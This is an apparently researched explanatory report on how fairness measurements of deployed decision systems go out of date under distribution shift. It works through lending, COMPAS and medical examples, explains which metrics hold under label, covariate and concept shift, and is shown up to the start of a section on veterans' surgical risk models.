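# Distribution shift and fairness: how measurements of bias in deployed AI go out of date

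## What does a fairness measurement measure, and how can it go out of date?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decision systems treat different groups of people, such as women and men, or Black and white applicants. Much of this work is measurement. An auditor sorts the people affected by a batch of decisions into groups and compares some rate between them, such as the share who got a loan or the share the system wrongly marked as a risk. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. It matters for fairness because every fairness figure comes from the data of one place and period, while the people, the economy and often the model keep changing. A system that passed its bias test in 2023 can fail the same test in 2026, or do better on it, although nobody set out to change how the system treats anyone.

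The systems in this report mostly score, price or select people in hospitals, courts, banks, tax offices and personnel departments. Lending is the easiest example to start with because most readers know roughly how a loan application works.

### One loan model, from form to decision

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on small personal loans. The model takes in features, which are recorded facts about an applicant: income, debts, length of credit history and missed payments. It has learned from old loans with known outcomes how these features relate to repayment, and it turns a new applicant's features into a score, the estimated probability that this person will repay. The lender then sets a threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, an applicant with a score of 0.74 gets the loan and one with 0.66 does not. Raising the threshold reduces the number of loans to people who will not repay, but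 it also means refusing more people who would have repaid. Lowering it has the opposite effects. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) treats US credit scores in this way, as a single number with a threshold.

Real systems have more stages than this. Upstart, a US lending platform, let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model under an agreement with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes three stages. A machine-learning model estimates the chance of default and of early repayment, a pricing engine turns that risk into an interest rate, and an approval engine rejects the applicant if the rate is above the maximum of every eligible lender. The cut-off therefore applies to the interest rate. An auditor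 can measure a gap at any of these stages, and the results can differ. For early 2021, the monitor found an approval gap for Black applicants large enough to pursue, while the gaps in interest rate and in the raw risk score were below its threshold.

### The rates an auditor compares

A protected group is one that shares a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. Say the imaginary lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and that the auditor somehow knows who would repay. (A real lender never learns this about the people it refuses, and about the others only after a wait of months or years, which goes by the name of label delay.)

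| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay: the base rate | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Approved: the selection rate | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |
| Approved among those who would repay: the true positive rate | 720 of 800 (90%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| Approved among those who would default: the false positive rate | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Would repay among those approved: the positive predictive value | 720 of 780 (92%) | 540 of 660 (82%) |

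"Positive" here means that the model predicts repayment. In medicine or criminal justice, a positive prediction usually means a bad outcome, such as disease or re-arrest, so a false positive can lead to treatment for a healthy patient or jail for a defendant who would not have been re-arrested.

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For group B it is 66 over 78, or about 0.85. Under the "four-fifths rule", a US rule of thumb from employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, so this lender passes. It would fail the stricter threshold of 0.90 that Relman Colfax applied to Upstart. The monitor argued for the stricter threshold on the grounds that a modeller can test alternatives to an automated system fairly easily, whereas the effect of replacing, say, a hiring test is much harder to predict.

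Calibration concerns the score itself, before any cut-off. A score is calibrated if, among people with a score of 0.70, about 70% repay, in both group A and group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain that this matters because, if the same score meant different repayment rates in the two groups, a loan officer would have a reason to treat people with equal scores differently according to their group.

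Two criteria come up constantly in the literature. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and the imaginary lender violates it, with 78% against 66%. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The lender satisfies it exactly. (They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, under which only the true positive rates must match: people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.)

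### Why the criteria conflict

The lender is fair by equalized odds, but 18% of the approved borrowers in group B will default, against 8% in group A. This is because the lender approves 30% of would-be defaulters in each group, and group B has twice as many of them. If the lender raised the cut-off for group B to even out the default rates, it would refuse a larger share of good borrowers in group B than in group A, which would violate equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues strongly criticize demographic parity too. A perfect model, which approved exactly the people who would repay, would break the rule by approving 80% of group A and 60% of group B. A lender could also satisfy the rule by choosing carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, as long as it approved the same percentage of each.

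Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet three fairness conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who truly belong to the positive class, and the same average score in both groups for people in the negative class. Meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives the same result for predictive values and error rates.

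This explained, and perhaps settled, a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of re-arrest. Critics said the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Defenders said its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims can be true. When re-arrest rates differ between groups and the tool is imperfect, equally calibrated scores must lead to some difference in error rates.

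The theorem depends on base rates, which describe a population in a particular period. Two groups may repay equally often when a lender chooses its fairness criteria but at different rates three years later. It would then be impossible for the lender to meet all of those criteria at once, even if it could before.

### Three kinds of shift

The standard classification goes by which part of the data moves. Write X for a person's features and Y for the outcome.

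- Under **covariate shift** the distribution of X changes, while people with given features stay as likely as before to have the outcome. Example: the lender starts advertising to students, so applicants now have shorter credit histories, but an applicant with any particular file repays as often as such applicants always did.
- Under **label shift** the base rate of Y changes, while people with the same outcome keep the same spread of features. Example: a factory closes and the share of applicants who default rises from 20% to 30%, though the defaulters' files look just as defaulters' files looked before, and the same goes for the repayers.
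- Under **concept shift** the relation between X and Y itself changes. Example: after a new law keeps medical debts off credit reports, a clean file no longer means what it meant, and applicants with clean files default more often than they used to.

These types of shift overlap. Under label shift, a fall in the base rate of repayment lowers every applicant's odds of repaying by the same factor, so the relationship between features and outcome changes too. Because the factor is the same for everyone, label shift is far easier to correct for than concept shift in general.

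To account for who is affected, the survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) lists two more kinds of shift: demographic shift, in which some groups become a larger or smaller part of the population, and dependence shift, in which the correlation between group and outcome changes. A closely related case is label shift that affects groups unequally. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) give the example of a hospital that trains a disease model on data from 2019 and tunes it to satisfy equalized odds. By 2023 the disease has become much more common in one group, while its rate in another has not changed. They prove that when only the outcome's frequency within each group changes, equalized odds still holds but demographic parity in general does not.

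Real events usually combine several kinds of shift. A recession changes who applies for loans, how many borrowers default, and what a missed payment indicates about a person, all at the same time. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because, as the hospital example suggests, the kind of shift determines which figures an auditor can still trust.

### What stands behind a figure

The imaginary lender's impact ratio of 0.85 is a statistic from a sample, so two audits of an unchanged system can produce different ratios by chance. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside and assume that the joint distribution of prediction, group and outcome is known. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an auditor cannot assume it. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the usual 95% interval around the lender's ratio runs from about 0.80 to 0.89. With 100 in each group and the same rates, it would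 run from about 0.71 to 1.01, and the auditor could not rule out either a clear breach of the four-fifths rule or perfect equality.

Apart from chance, the result of a fairness measurement depends on the population, the period, the group categories and the version of the model. A change in any of these can make the result out of date.

A change in the population can change a model's measured performance even when the model stays the same. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, report on a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, the hospital had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case, a positive predictive value of about 5%. After the hospital began applying the model to a much broader set of patients in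 February 2021, the median rose to 136, a predictive value below 1%. Among the original kind of patients, it was 22, close to its earlier level. These figures cover patients as a whole and don't compare groups, but positive predictive value is one of the measures that fairness auditors compare, and a comparison from the first year would have been a poor guide to the second.

Upstart offers a small example of how a result can vary with the period measured. For the first quarter of 2021, the monitor calculated an approval ratio that favoured Hispanic applicants over the comparison group. By the first quarter of 2022, the ratio was unfavourable to them, though not below 0.90, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022). The monitor calculated the earlier figure and Upstart reported the later one, so some of the change may come from a difference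 in method. Elsewhere, the gap between test and use can be far longer than a year. Liu (2026) notes in *Fairness Drift* that the credit-score models US mortgage lenders had to use dated from the early 2000s, and that replacements were not approved until 2022.

Group categories are often estimates, though they look like the most solid of the four. Outside mortgages, US lenders usually have no record of an applicant's race or sex. In the data that Relman Colfax used, sex was estimated from first names, and race and national origin from surnames and addresses. The race and national origin estimates gave each person a probability of belonging to each group, so someone with even odds of being Black or white counted as half a person in both. The monitor left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable. It divided age groups at 62. If it had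 defined any of these groups differently, the same model decisions would have produced different ratios.

A company can replace a model before an audit of it is finished. Relman Colfax, which was monitoring Upstart's lending model, had identified an alternative that would probably have been workable and had smaller disparities for Black applicants, but Upstart then replaced the model being tested. Relman Colfax saw no point in recommending changes to an outdated model, so it recommended that Upstart run the same tests on the new one. Its last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes the earlier findings as findings about a prior version. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, had allowed for some of this in a November 2020 letter that required Upstart to give advance notice of significant model changes, report on how its customers and the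 model's performance were changing, and periodically repeat its tests for adverse impact.

A "version" has to include the decision threshold. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2021) gives a made-up case in which two groups have differently shaped score distributions. At one threshold, about 95% of each group gets a positive prediction, which is demographic parity. At a slightly different threshold, the shares are 60% and 90%. A lender that tightens its standards in a bad year may create a similar gap without changing the model.

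### Unbiased with respect to whom?

Starting from "unbiased data" may not avoid these problems, although people often hope it will. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, think the phrase "biased data" covers too many different problems to be useful, and the same is true of "unbiased data". If "unbiased" means representative, the claim depends on both the dataset and the reference population it is judged against. A dataset that represents Boston well may represent Indianapolis badly, and one that represented Boston well 30 years ago probably does not represent it today, even though its records have not changed.

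ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, shows what can be hidden when a reference population isn't specified. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of its images come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. It might pass as a sample of American and European photographs, but it is plainly not a representative sample of the world's. A classifier trained on it did worse at recognising, for example, bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan and India.

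A model can produce unequal results even when its dataset matches the reference population perfectly. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a faithful sample contains few of its members, and the model will tend to be less reliable for them. Biased labels may also cause unequal results. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer who fixes a smile detector's errors on women by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague tries the same fix on a model that rates job candidates, but it fails because the model learned from the ratings of people who marked women down, and more such ratings repeat the bias. Sampling and labels both need to be checked against the people the model will be used on, who change over time.

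### The term "fairness drift"

Machine-learning engineers have long used "drift" to mean the slow decay of a model's accuracy. By 2021, published work had raised the concern that fairness might decay too. Ghosh and colleagues argued that when a model makes sensitive decisions, the effect of drift on fairness deserves at least as much attention as its effect on accuracy. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), which describes Amazon's commercial monitoring tool, used a lending model as an example and warned that measuring the initial bias does not guarantee that the model will remain fair.

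Davis and colleagues used the term "fairness drift" in 2022, in the article that describes the Vanderbilt suicide model, and defined it as "differential performance drift across subpopulations". The term is often credited to a later study. Liu, for example, credits *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which followed surgical risk models for US veterans over a decade. Two of the three people who wrote the 2022 article, Sharon Davis and Michael Matheny, also worked on the 2025 study, so the later credit goes to much the same people but dates the term three years too late.

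The 2022 definition is a little narrow because a selection rate is not a measure of performance. A gap in loan approvals, for example, can widen while the model predicts repayment as well as ever for both groups. A more useful definition of fairness drift is any change over time in a deployed system's measured gap between groups. Davis and colleagues name two causes: the data may shift differently for different groups, or updating the model may itself open a gap. Liu stresses that the gap can shrink as well as grow, even when the algorithm doesn't change.

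## Which fairness measures fail under which kind of change?

An auditor who knows what kind of shift has occurred can often work out which old fairness figures are still accurate without waiting for new outcomes, because the effect of each kind of shift on each measure follows mostly from arithmetic.

### When a group's base rate changes

The cleanest results come from Asiaee and Aryan, who study label shift that may differ between groups. In lending, for example, group B may come to include more applicants who would default, while the files of its defaulters and of its good borrowers look the same as they did before.

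Under that assumption, the true positive rate (TPR) can't change. The model applies a fixed rule to features, so if the good borrowers in group B have the same mix of features as last year, the model approves the same share of them. The false positive rate (FPR) stays the same for the same reason. Equalized odds compares only these two rates across groups, so a model that satisfied it before the shift still does, and any existing gap stays the same size.

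The selection rate behaves differently because it mixes good borrowers and would-be defaulters. Every approved applicant is one or the other, so for each group:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

The first term counts the approved applicants who would repay. Dividing it by the whole gives the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (base rate × TPR) ÷ selection rate

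Both formulas contain the base rate, so both quantities can change when it does. Suppose two groups each have a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.2 and a repayment rate of 0.5, so they are equal on every measure. Then a large employer closes in the region where most of group B lives, and group B's repayment rate falls to 0.3.

| | Group A in both years, group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 |
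| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Repayment among people with a score of 0.70 | 70% | 50% |

The impact ratio is now 0.38 over 0.50, or 0.76. The lender fails the four-fifths rule with its model untouched. (It would have crossed the line when group B's repayment rate reached one third.)

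The last row of the table follows from Bayes' rule, assuming the scores were calibrated before the shift. Group B's overall odds of repayment fell from 1:1 to 3:7, and label shift multiplies every member's odds by the same factor, 3/7. In group B, a score of 0.70 used to mean odds of 7:3 and now means even odds. Label shift therefore breaks calibration, although it preserves equalized odds. A loan officer who sees a score of 0.70 is now looking at a 70% chance of repayment if the applicant is in group A, but a 50% chance if the applicant is in group B.

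A change in the base rate shifts the selection rate more when the model is more accurate. The first formula can be rewritten as selection rate = FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR), so the effect of the base rate is proportional to TPR − FPR, which measures how well the model tells repayers from defaulters. With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, the impact ratio in the example would have dropped to 0.64, whereas approving people by coin flip would have kept it at 1.

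Whether group B now gets too few loans depends on the measure. Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, favour proportional equality, under which the ratio of the groups' selection rates should match the ratio of their base rates. In the example, group B's base rate is now 0.60 times the other group's, but its selection rate is 0.76 times the other group's, so by this criterion it gets too many loans. By demographic parity it gets too few, and by equalized odds nothing has changed. Biswas and Mukherjee worry mostly about the reverse case in criminal justice, where a group's reoffending rate falls and a tool trained on the older, higher rate keeps labelling too many of its members as dangerous.

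### Can demographic parity ever survive?

A lender might hope to find a model that satisfies demographic parity both before and after a change in base rates. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model can do this only in special cases. The proof takes a few lines. Parity before the shift means that FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR) comes to the same number in both groups. Parity after the shift means the same thing with the new base rates. Subtract one equation from the other and the standalone FPR terms cancel, which leaves this condition:

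change in A's base rate × (TPR − FPR in A) = change in B's base rate × (TPR − FPR in B)

A model meets this condition if it cannot distinguish repayers from defaulters in either group, because both sides are then zero. Otherwise, the two changes in base rate have to balance exactly, and there is no reason to expect an economic change or an epidemic to produce that balance.

Contrary to a remark just before the paper's theorem, changing both base rates by the same proportion does not generally preserve parity. It does so only if the groups also have the same FPR, a condition the remark omits. For example, a model with a TPR of 0.8 in both groups selects 50% of each if one group has a base rate of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.2, and the other has a base rate of 0.25 and an FPR of 0.4. If both base rates rise by a fifth, to 0.6 and 0.3, the model selects 56% of the first group and 52% of the second.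 The theorem's condition is correct, but its proof omits the case where TPR equals FPR in only one group. That group's base rate can then change by any amount without affecting parity, as long as the other group's stays the same.

Under label shift, equal positive predictive values stay equal if and only if the base-rate odds change by the same factor in both groups. This is because the predictive value, expressed as odds, equals the base-rate odds times TPR/FPR, and label shift doesn't change TPR/FPR. This condition is simpler than the "nonlinear constraint" in the paper.

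Asiaee and Aryan confirm their formulas in simulations. On synthetic data, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 however far they moved the base rates, while the parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 0.2. These results mainly check the algebra, because they built the data so that the assumption would hold. They also offer an algorithm that resets the cut-offs to restore parity.

### An accidental test on COMPAS

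An error in a COMPAS dataset comes closer to a real test. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their COMPAS risk scores and later arrests, and researchers have used them ever since. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year follow-up rule unevenly. Among people screened after 1 April 2014, it dropped those who had not reoffended, because it could not follow them for two years, but kept those who had. The file therefore contains 998 too many reoffenders.

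Removing the extra reoffenders lowers the base rate but barely changes the share of reoffenders with a medium or high score, because COMPAS had given such scores to 62% of the extra reoffenders and 63% of the other reoffenders. The difference between the two versions of the file is therefore almost pure label shift. Across all defendants, the reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2% and the positive predictive value from 0.61 to 0.52. The figures by race are as follows.

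| | Base rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, original file | 0.51 | 0.448 | 0.63 |
| Black defendants, corrected file | 0.43 | 0.448 | 0.55 |
| White defendants, original file | 0.39 | 0.235 | 0.59 |
| White defendants, corrected file | 0.30 | 0.235 | 0.49 |

The correction removes only people who reoffended, so it cannot change the false positive rates. It could have changed the share of reoffenders whom the tool missed, but that share barely moved, at 37% in both versions. ProPublica's main finding, that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white defendants, still holds. The tool's maker had based its defence on positive and negative predictive values, and both change. The positive predictive values fall, and the gap between the races grows from four points to six. The negative predictive values, meaning the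 share of people labelled low-risk who did not reoffend, rise from 0.65 to 0.73 for Black defendants and from 0.71 to 0.78 for white defendants.

The same mistake seems to have misled later work on drift. Biswas and Mukherjee cite the COMPAS file as a real example of label shift because its reoffending rate jumps between 2013 and 2014, from 33% to 64% for white defendants and from 49% to 71% for Black defendants. But everyone in the file with a screening date after 1 April 2014 is a reoffender, so much of the jump, perhaps nearly all of it, must come from how ProPublica assembled the file. Asiaee and Aryan modelled their COMPAS test on the same 2013–2014 split.

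### When the mix of people changes

Covariate shift, in which some kinds of people become more common but the risk for each kind stays the same, has the opposite effect. Error rates change, but scores that were right for each kind of person stay right, so calibration holds.

A hypothetical tool gives each defendant in a group a score of 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, equal to their true probability of reoffending. The court flags everyone above 0.5. At first, 50% of the group score 0.2, 30% score 0.6 and 20% score 0.9. Later the police make fewer minor arrests, and the shares become 30%, 50% and 20%.

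Out of 100 defendants in the first period, 54 will not reoffend: 40 of the 50 with a low score, 12 of the 30 with a middle score and 2 of the 20 with a high score. The court flags everyone with a middle or high score, including 14 of these 54, so the false positive rate is 26%. In the second period, 46 will not reoffend (24 with a low score, 20 with a middle score and 2 with a high score). The court flags 22 of them, so the rate rises to 48%.

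| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 46% | 54% |
| Selection rate (flagged) | 50% | 70% |
| True positive rate | 78% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 72% | 69% |
| Reoffending among people with a score of 0.6 | 60% | 60% |

If a second group kept the original mix, the tool would have satisfied equalized odds in the first period and missed it by 22 points in the second, even though the court used the same cut-off throughout and the meaning of the scores did not change.

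An auditor could not tell from the base rate alone which kind of shift had occurred. A rise from 46% to 54% could also come from pure label shift. In that case, the false positive rate would have stayed at 26%, the share of people flagged would have reached only 54%, and people with a score of 0.6 would have had a risk of about 67%.

Two groups held to the same standard will usually have different error rates, a problem economists call infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain it in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. In law and economics, equal treatment usually means applying the same cut-off to everyone, which here is the level of risk at which a court's decision changes from release to detention. Error rates, however, average over everyone on either side of the cut-off, so they depend on how many people in each group are far from it.

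A group's false positive rate can even improve because the group is doing worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start enforcing minor drug laws, mostly against Black people. The new defendants have a low risk of violence, so the courts release them. This increases the number of Black defendants who will not reoffend but not the number wrongly detained, so the false positive rate for Black defendants falls. In the example above, 50 extra arrests of people with a score of 0.2 would lower the original rate of 26% to 15%.

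Calibration can also fail when the mix of people changes, unless everyone with the same score has the same risk, which auditors don't usually check. Suppose half the people with a score of 0.6 have a risk of 0.4 and the other half have a risk of 0.8. The score is calibrated because their average risk is 0.6. If the lower-risk group grows to three quarters of them, the average falls to 0.5 and the score is wrong, even though nobody's risk has changed. Scores that group people with different risks are common, and Corbett-Davies and Goel show that they can also hide discrimination. For example, a bank could score applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their incomes, and refuse creditworthy Black applicants in poor districts while its scores remain calibrated.

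A stricter property called multicalibration reduces this problem by requiring scores to be right within many overlapping subgroups as well as on average. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), this guarantee carries over to a new population if the subgroups and weightings used in training can closely reproduce the change in the population's makeup. Staying calibrated therefore depends partly on the developer having chosen the right subgroups beforehand.

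### Group sizes, and the mix inside a group

A change in the groups' relative sizes doesn't by itself change the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, analyze the case where one group's share of the population grows while the makeup of each group stays the same. If a model accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other, the gap stays at 40 points. Only the overall acceptance rate changes, moving linearly from 80% when everyone belongs to the first group to 40% when everyone belongs to the second. Taturyan and colleagues define a model as fair if its overall acceptance rate doesn't depend on the groups' shares. The largest possible change in that rate equals the demographic parity gap.

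A group such as women includes people who live in different regions and apply for different jobs, and the group's selection rate is a weighted average of the rates for these subgroups. Suppose an employer uses one screening tool for sales and engineering jobs. The tool recommends 60% of the men who apply for sales and 20% of the men who apply for engineering. Equal numbers of men apply for each, so the tool recommends 40% of men overall.

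| Women's applications | Women recommended in sales | Women recommended in engineering | All women recommended | Impact ratio, both jobs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half for sales, half for engineering | 60% | 20% | 40% | 1.00 |
| A quarter for sales, the rest for engineering | 60% | 20% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Three quarters for sales, with a tool that disfavours women | 42% | 14% | 35% | 0.88 |

In the second row, a recruitment drive has brought in many more women engineers. Women have the same chance as men in each job, but the employer fails the four-fifths rule. In the third row, the tool recommends women at 0.70 of the men's rate in both jobs, but the employer passes. The mix of applicants can create a gap or hide one, and someone who sees only the pooled ratio can't tell whether either has happened.

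Pooled error rates and predictive values can move in the same way. Employers can address this by publishing the rates for each job separately, or by recomputing women's overall rate using last year's mix of jobs and comparing it with last year's rate. Both methods need larger samples than many employers have, because each job has only some of the applicants.

### When features stop meaning what they meant

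In the jobs example, anyone with the job titles can find the cause, but often the relevant variable is missing from the data. Suppose two groups of people have a score of 0.6 and reoffend at different rates, but no recorded feature distinguishes them. If one group becomes more common, the reoffending rate among people with identical files changes. Given only the recorded features, this is concept shift. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that concept shift is especially common in tabular data, the rows and columns that lenders and courts use, because of missing variables and confounding. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* ranks it as the hardest of the standard shifts.

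Concept shift can make every fairness measure that uses the outcome (error rates, predictive values and calibration) out of date. Without further assumptions about how the relation between features and outcome changed, there is no bound on how much these measures can change. Selection rates don't use the outcome, so if the features and the model stay the same, the model selects the same people as before, and demographic parity and the impact ratio don't change. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) states this as a formal result. In practice, the features may change too. For example, a law that keeps medical debts off credit reports also changes many credit files, which changes selection rates. Even when the features don't change, the impact ratio may stay the same while the model's predictions become worthless for one group.

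Mishler and Dalmasso focus mainly on concept shift caused by the model's own use. Institutions predict bad outcomes in order to prevent them, and if they succeed, the relation between features and outcome changes. They simulate two groups of loan applicants, with high incomes for 80% of one group and 60% of the other. The outcome is whether an applicant becomes a homeowner. A low-income applicant has a 30% chance without the loan. The loan multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the chance to about 81%.

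At the start, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants in both groups. About 45% of those applicants then become homeowners, so a prediction that they won't is right 55% of the time in either group. Suppose loan officers respond to these negative predictions by approving more low-income applicants from the poorer group, to help that group. If its approval rate rose to 80%, about 71% of its low-income applicants would become homeowners, and the negative prediction would be right only 29% of the time, compared with 55% in the other group. The model's predictive values would no longer be equal because the poorer group's outcomes had improved.

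A second simulated predictor satisfied equalized odds at first but stopped satisfying it in much the same way, even as its accuracy improved. The applicants were identical before and after.

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend counterfactual measures instead, which use the outcome that would follow from one fixed course of action, such as whether a defendant would reoffend if released. A judge's decision can't change that outcome, so the measure stays stable when only the decisions change. This protection is narrower than their conclusion suggests. They assume that people's responses to each course of action stay the same, but a recession or a new law would change those responses. An auditor also can't observe the counterfactual outcome for anyone who got the other decision, and has to estimate it from assumptions about which people the judge released and why.

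### Changes against measures

The table shows what happens to a comparison between groups when one thing changes and the model and cut-off stay the same. "Move" means that the figures change in general, though the effects can cancel out for particular numbers, as in the exceptions to the parity theorem.

| What changes | Selection rates (demographic parity, impact ratio) | Error rates (equalized odds) | Positive predictive value | Calibration |
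|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base rate within a group (label shift) | Move | Hold | Moves | Fails |
| The mix of features within a group (covariate shift) | Move | Move | Moves | Holds if scores are right for each kind of person |
| The groups' shares of the population | Hold | Hold | Holds | Holds |
| The mix of jobs or regions within a group | Move if pooled, hold within each job | Move if pooled, hold within each job | Moves if pooled, holds within each job | Holds if scores are right within each job |
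| The relation between features and outcome (concept shift) | Hold | Move | Moves | Fails |

### Is stability a reason to prefer equalized odds?

Asiaee and Aryan call equalized odds "an attractive choice" where people expect base rates to shift differently between groups. If error rates stay valid while base rates change, a lender can measure them once and rely on them even in a year when more borrowers default. This saves time, because the auditor has to wait for outcomes to measure error rates.

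Medical researchers have argued over the same assumption for decades. They call the true positive rate sensitivity, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate. The textbook view is that both are properties of the test and don't depend on how common the disease is. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* tells readers to treat them as "inherently stable measures", though it concedes that this isn't strictly true in practice.

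Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, argue that a test's error rates often change when a disease becomes more or less common. Most diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when blood sugar is above a threshold, and most test errors occur in people near that threshold. When diabetes becomes more common because the whole population's blood sugar has risen, the number of people near the threshold also changes, which changes both error rates. In their simulation, sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30% as the disease went from rare to common.

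For example, a family doctor might want to use a test for bacterial infection, which about 10% of the doctor's patients with symptoms have. In a hospital study, the test had a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. If the doctor uses the formula for predictive value to adjust that result for the lower base rate, a positive test appears to mean a 78% chance of infection. In a study of the general population, sensitivity was 72% and specificity 92%, which makes the chance 50%. Correcting only for the base rate gave too high a figure because infected and uninfected patients were easier to tell apart in the hospital study.

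Real data suggest that the effect is common but usually smaller than this. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant link between disease prevalence and the test's sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each one-point rise in prevalence. The more recent *Diagnostic accuracy of ultrasound models for assessment of ovarian tumors* pools 96 studies and finds that both measures vary with the share of patients who have cancer. For one widely used index, specificity was 94.8% where cancer was less common and 89.9% where it was more common.

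If a slope of that size applied to the lending example, where the base rate fell by 20 points, group B's false positive rate would fall from 0.20 to between 0.10 and 0.18. Equalized odds would no longer hold exactly, but the gap would be smaller than the 22 points in the covariate-shift example. The demographic parity gap would also widen, because group B would lose still more approvals. The slope comes from diagnostic tests, and credit may well behave differently.

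Equalized odds may hold up less well in credit. Label shift is most plausible where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Asiaee and Aryan also list credit among their examples, but income and debt are at least partly causes of repayment, so an economic shock will often change the features first. That is closer to covariate shift, under which equalized odds is not guaranteed to keep holding.

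Corbett-Davies and Goel object to equalized odds for another reason, which would apply even if error rates never changed. They don't think error rates should be equal. In the Broward County data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested again for violent offences, and the estimated risks differ accordingly. Suppose the right policy is to detain everyone with a risk above 25%. To equalize the false positive rates with the least loss, a court would have to use cut-offs of 17% for one race and 31% for the other. (The paper assigns the 17% to Black defendants. That must be a slip, since it goes on to say that white defendants face the overly strict standard.) The court would then detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with a higher risk, and if most victims of violence know their attackers, much of the resulting harm would fall on Black communities.

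A court could equalize false positive rates between groups by making its predictions worse. When researchers made the risk scores of Black defendants less precise by averaging low-risk and high-risk people together, the gap in false positive rates closed only once the scores were barely better than chance.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument depends heavily on the risk estimates being accurate. They acknowledge that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. If this biases the scores, applying the same cut-off to both groups does not hold them to the same standard. Someone who distrusts the scores has a fair reason to look at error rates as well, although arrest data distort those too.

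The argument from stability is weaker than either of these positions because it favours a different criterion for each kind of shift: equalized odds if base rates change, calibration if the mix of people changes, and demographic parity if the meaning of the features changes. It is a good guide to which figures an auditor should measure again first, but using it to choose a criterion requires a forecast. A lender that adopts equalized odds for its stability in a recession is assuming that more people will default but that defaulters' files will look the same as before. That seems a poor assumption, since a recession seldom changes base rates alone.

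## How far has fairness moved in health care and criminal justice?

An auditor can use arithmetic to work out which figures a change may invalidate, but not how large real changes are. To measure those, researchers have to follow one model for years and repeatedly compare its results between groups. Long records of this kind exist for surgical patients at US veterans' hospitals, young people in Chicago born up to 17 years apart, and people leaving US federal prisons.

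### Ten years of surgical risk scores

Davis and colleagues (2025) used the records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build and test three models that estimate a patient's risk of death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models copy the design of a risk calculator that American surgeons have used for more than ten years to advise patients before an operation, and they do not include race as a feature. The researchers trained the models on operations from 2013, applied them to the 1,567,321 operations that followed up to September 2023, and recomputed the results every quarter for Black and white patients and for women and men.

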